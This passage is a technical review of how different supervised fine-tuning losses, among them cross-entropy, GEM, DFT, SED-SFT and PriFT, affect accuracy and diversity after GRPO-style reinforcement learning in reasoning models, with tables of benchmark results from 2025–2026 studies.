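Developers of reasoning models usually follow SFT with reinforcement learning, so they care about accuracy after both stages. Critics of cross-entropy therefore make their main practical argument about the second stage. They argue that reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model samples, so it can achieve little if SFT has removed the good alternatives. Li and colleagues give this as one of their reasons for developing GEM. A high pass@k after SFT, such as InfoSFT's at eight attempts, supports the argument only indirectly, because it shows that the model can produce right answers but not that later training will make use of them. In 2026, several groups tested the argument directly by running the same reinforcement learning on models fine-tuned with different losses.

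### When a group of answers gives no signal

GRPO samples several answers to one problem, scores each as right (1) or wrong (0), and subtracts the group's average from each score. If two answers out of eight are right, the average is 0.25. Each right answer then gets +0.75 and becomes more likely, while each wrong one gets −0.25 and becomes less likely. If all eight are wrong or all are right, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

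Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, calculate how often this happens. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the share of groups of size g that give no signal is

(1 − p)^g + p^g

If each sampled answer is correct with probability p, the chance that a group of eight independent samples is all correct or all wrong is 85% at p = 0.02, 50% at p = 0.083, less than 1% at p = 0.5 and 43% at p = 0.9.

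The formula depends only on the chance of success, so eight different wrong answers give the model no more signal than eight copies of the same one. Diversity helps only if it makes some answers in a group right and others wrong. In the earlier comparison of two models with the same pass@1, the model that always solves the first problem and never the second gets no signal from either, while the model that solves each half the time gets a signal from 99% of its groups. Developers can also reduce the number of groups that give no signal without changing SFT, by dropping problems that are too easy or too hard or by sampling more answers per group. With 16 answers per group, half the groups give no signal at p = 0.042.

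*Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) looked for this effect in Olmo 3 7B by fine-tuning one copy on solutions that used varied approaches and another on solutions that used similar ones. Each copy then answered 64 mathematics problems eight times. The first copy gave a mix of right and wrong answers on 54.7% of the problems and the second on 46.9%, a difference of five problems. The figure before SFT was 51.6%. After the same reinforcement learning, the first copy had better coverage, and its advantage grew with the number of attempts. This supports the argument, but the experiment changed the fine-tuning data rather than the loss.

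### SED-SFT

Chen, Liu and Meng (2026), in *SED-SFT*, a short paper at the ACL conference, designed a loss specifically to prepare models for reinforcement learning. They argue that GEM encourages variety everywhere, including at tokens where only one choice makes sense. SED-SFT therefore adds up the probabilities of the model's two most likely tokens at each position. If the total is above a threshold, the position gets ordinary cross-entropy. In the main experiments, the threshold exempts about 70% of positions. The rest get an extra term, where p is the probability of the demonstrated token:

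L = −ln p + (p − ½)²

Chen and colleagues describe the extra term as pushing p towards 0.5, but cross-entropy outweighs it, so the total loss is still lowest at p = 1. The token weight is 1 + p − 2p², which is 1.13 at p = 0.25, 1 at p = 0.5 and 0.28 at p = 0.9. SED-SFT therefore acts much like a mild focal loss at the selected positions.

They fine-tuned two instruction-tuned models on 20,000 examples and then trained them with GRPO on 2,069 mathematics problems. They chose these from a set of 5,000, keeping only the problems that the original Qwen model got right in some of eight attempts and wrong in others. The table shows average accuracy on eight mathematics tests, before and after reinforcement learning.

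| SFT loss | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 43.3 → 56.0 | 22.3 → 35.7 |
| GEM | 40.9 → 55.5 | 20.6 → 32.7 |
| DFT | 54.2 → 55.4 | 25.4 → 31.0 |
| SED-SFT at every position | 42.2 → 56.6 | 21.5 → 35.1 |
| SED-SFT | 42.3 → 57.2 | 22.0 → 37.7 |

DFT had the highest accuracy after SFT on both models and the lowest after reinforcement learning. On Qwen, all the losses finished within two points of each other, so DFT may have started close to the limit of what this training could achieve. Such a limit can't explain the result on Llama, where DFT finished almost five points behind cross-entropy.

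More diversity did not always mean a better result. On AIME problems, Llama's answers had a Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) of 51.3 with DFT, 43.1 with cross-entropy, 38.5 with GEM and 35.6 with SED-SFT. GEM produced more varied answers than cross-entropy but had a worse final result on both models.

SED-SFT's advantage is fragile. On Llama, it scored 2.1 points higher than cross-entropy when it exempted 70% of positions, but exempting 50% or 80% gave 35.7, the same as cross-entropy, and exempting 20% gave 34.2. Two tests account for more than half of the 2.1-point gain. One is the small AMC set, and the other used a single answer per problem.

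### The same reinforcement learning after other losses

GEM did better in *Learning While Staying Curious* by Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026). They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B for three epochs on 46,000 mathematics problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1, then ran 500 steps of GRPO. Their own method, CurioSFT, adds a second target to cross-entropy, taken from a slowly updated copy of the model at a raised temperature. Entropy rises most where the copy is already uncertain. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

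| SFT method | Accuracy after SFT | Entropy after SFT | Accuracy after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2 | 0.15 | 47.3 |
| Cross-entropy | 48.5 | 0.31 | 53.7 |
| DFT | 48.4 | 0.29 | 54.4 |
| GEM | 49.3 | 0.66 | 56.2 |
| Proximal SFT | 50.3 | 0.32 | 56.8 |
| CurioSFT | 51.0 | 0.43 | 58.7 |

GEM finished 2.5 points above cross-entropy here, but Proximal SFT scored slightly higher than GEM with half the entropy. Cross-entropy also left the model with more entropy than it had before fine-tuning, so its lower final score doesn't show that SFT reduced the base model's diversity.

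*GIFT* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) changes the target distribution instead. It adds a constant to the base model's logit for the demonstrated token and trains the model towards the resulting probabilities. With a constant of 3, the demonstrated token in the earlier four-token example has a target probability of 0.83, and the other three keep their original ratio of 4 to 3 to 1. After the same GRPO training, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 59.6% on six mathematics and programming tests with GIFT, 56.3% with Proximal SFT and 55.1% with cross-entropy. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 39.1%, 35.5% and 34.1%. DFT and Anchored SFT did badly. However, SFT lasted six epochs, and a cross-entropy model trained for fewer epochs might have been a stronger baseline.

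*PriFT* comes closest to a controlled test of the argument. It applied DAPO, a variant of GRPO, to models fine-tuned with four losses. The table gives average accuracy and pass@16 on mathematics before and after DAPO.

| SFT loss | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, accuracy | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, pass@16 | Qwen3-8B-Base, accuracy | Qwen3-8B-Base, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 17.8 → 32.2 | 50.3 → 61.6 | 23.2 → 42.7 | 55.0 → 70.2 |
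| DFT | 31.4 → 35.2 | 54.2 → 59.1 | 36.4 → 39.6 | 57.4 → 59.4 |
| PriFT-prob | 31.4 → 38.6 | 63.7 → 66.0 | 36.7 → 46.2 | 63.8 → 70.2 |
| PriFT-mass | 32.7 → 39.0 | 64.5 → 67.2 | 39.2 → 47.7 | 65.6 → 67.6 |

DFT and PriFT-prob started with almost the same accuracy, but PriFT-prob solved more problems within 16 attempts. After DAPO, PriFT-prob was more accurate than DFT by 3.4 points on the smaller model and 6.6 points on the larger one. This fits the argument that, when two models are equally accurate, the one that can solve more problems over repeated attempts gains more from reinforcement learning.

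Reinforcement learning raised accuracy the most after cross-entropy fine-tuning on both models, although cross-entropy had the lowest pass@16 at the start. Part of that gain is probably easy to obtain, because reinforcement learning can remove the stray tokens that spoil cross-entropy models' answers at temperature 1.0. Final accuracy is therefore a better basis for comparison than the gain.

A loss can also prepare a model for reinforcement learning without being designed for diversity. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* proposes PEAR, which gives a token more weight when the rest of the example is likely under the model being trained, relative to the model that wrote the example. This is meant to avoid teaching the model openings that it could not continue successfully by itself. On three Qwen models, average accuracy on five mathematics tests after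 GRPO was four to six points higher with PEAR than with cross-entropy. PEAR also did better than DFT and Proximal SFT.

*GFT* also reports larger gains than SFT on harder tests after GRPO. But its method already learns by comparing answers within groups, so the comparison doesn't test a supervised loss alone. Each of these studies found that its own method did best, and none reports tuning how long to train with cross-entropy to get the best result after reinforcement learning.

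### Predicting the final result

In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models with SFT and then GRPO, varying the data and the number of epochs but not the loss. They used each measure taken after SFT to predict how the models would rank after GRPO, then compared the predicted and actual rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 when the two rankings are identical.

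| What varied | Model | pass@1 | pass@64 | Loss on unseen examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data and epochs | Llama3-8B-Instruct | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Amount of data and epochs | Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Choice of examples | Llama3-8B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.94 | – |
| Choice of examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct | 0.70 | 0.98 | – |

Pass@64 was clearly a better guide than pass@1. Qwen3-4B was an exception, because its final accuracy barely changed with the amount of SFT data.

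Performance after reinforcement learning is harder to predict from SFT results when models are fine-tuned with different losses. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* compared 19 models on logic puzzles and found that accuracy, pass@k at large k and majority voting after SFT each sometimes failed to match how the losses ranked after reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, cross-entropy restricted to likely tokens, which is similar to the thresholded loss that did well in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, was the best loss after SFT but the worst after GRPO.

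Entropy is no more reliable. In the CurioSFT comparison, final accuracy has a rank correlation of 0.9 with accuracy after SFT and 0.6 with entropy, although five methods are too few to be conclusive. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) trained one agent only on its actions and another on both its actions and its observations. The two began GRPO with similar reward and entropy, but the second finished with higher reward and entropy.

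Aphale and Liu make the strongest case that a model with higher entropy does better in reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B for between 1 and 5.8 epochs and then ran 400 steps of GRPO. With more epochs of fine-tuning, pass@1 before GRPO rose from 15.1% to 18.7% and entropy fell from 0.23 to 0.12. The highest pass@10 during GRPO fell from 80.6% to 48.1%. Pass@64 before GRPO was about 90% to 93% throughout, so it was of little use for telling the checkpoints apart.

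Their more precise test, with 128 samples per problem instead of 20, gives a much smaller difference. After GRPO, pass@10 was 59.7% for the one-epoch model and 55.3% for the 5.8-epoch model. GRPO lowered pass@10 for all five checkpoints. In the same experiment with DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, which solved at least 35% of problems per attempt before GRPO, the number of fine-tuning epochs made little difference to the final result. The formula for wasted groups predicts this contrast, since low-entropy models are most at risk when they also solve few problems.

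### Noise, sharp starts and later training

Extra entropy can come from useless alternatives. When Aphale and Liu added label smoothing to the 5.8-epoch Qwen model, pass@1 before GRPO rose to 60.0%, but the highest pass@10 during GRPO was 21.4%, the lowest in the study. Zhao and colleagues also found that label smoothing made the final result worse. Wang and colleagues used an entropy bonus to raise entropy during SFT and saw no improvement in pass@32. Zhao and colleagues, however, got a moderate benefit from such a bonus after GRPO.

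Most of the evidence suggests that a more diverse fine-tuned model gains more from reinforcement learning, although a less diverse one might in principle benefit if it is more accurate and so receives more rewards from the beginning. In *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025), which trained agents to navigate screens, the model with one epoch of SFT started reinforcement learning with a lower reward than models with more, but it learned faster and finished highest.

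Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model with cross-entropy for either 2 or 32 epochs in *When RL Fails after SFT*. The longer training cut entropy from 0.184 to 0.024 and raised average accuracy on five mathematics tests from 10.8% to 11.8%. After reinforcement learning with GRPO, the 2-epoch model reached 20.0% and the 32-epoch model 17.5%. A model trained with DFT went from 11.7% to 18.3%, so stopping cross-entropy early worked better than changing to DFT. Averaging the 32-epoch model's weights with the base model's before GRPO raised its final score from 17.5% to 19.3%.

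Missing signal can't fully explain the 32-epoch model's poor result. Its gradients during GRPO were larger than the two-epoch model's, yet its weights changed less. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a loss of plasticity, meaning that earlier training had left weights that further updates could not easily improve. But in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), continuing SFT until the model had nearly memorised its examples neither helped nor harmed later reinforcement learning, while stopping too early did harm it.

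Reinforcement learning also changes diversity. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) found that SFT raised pass@k on AIME problems, while reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but reduced pass@k and the variety of answers. In Olmo 3, diversity fell slightly during reinforcement learning in the Instruct line and rose slightly in the Think line. In *PriFT*, DAPO raised pass@16 whichever loss had been used for fine-tuning, and on Qwen3-8B-Base the model fine-tuned with cross-entropy went from the lowest pass@16 to a tie for the highest. A developer who wants varied answers from the finished model therefore has to measure diversity again after reinforcement learning.
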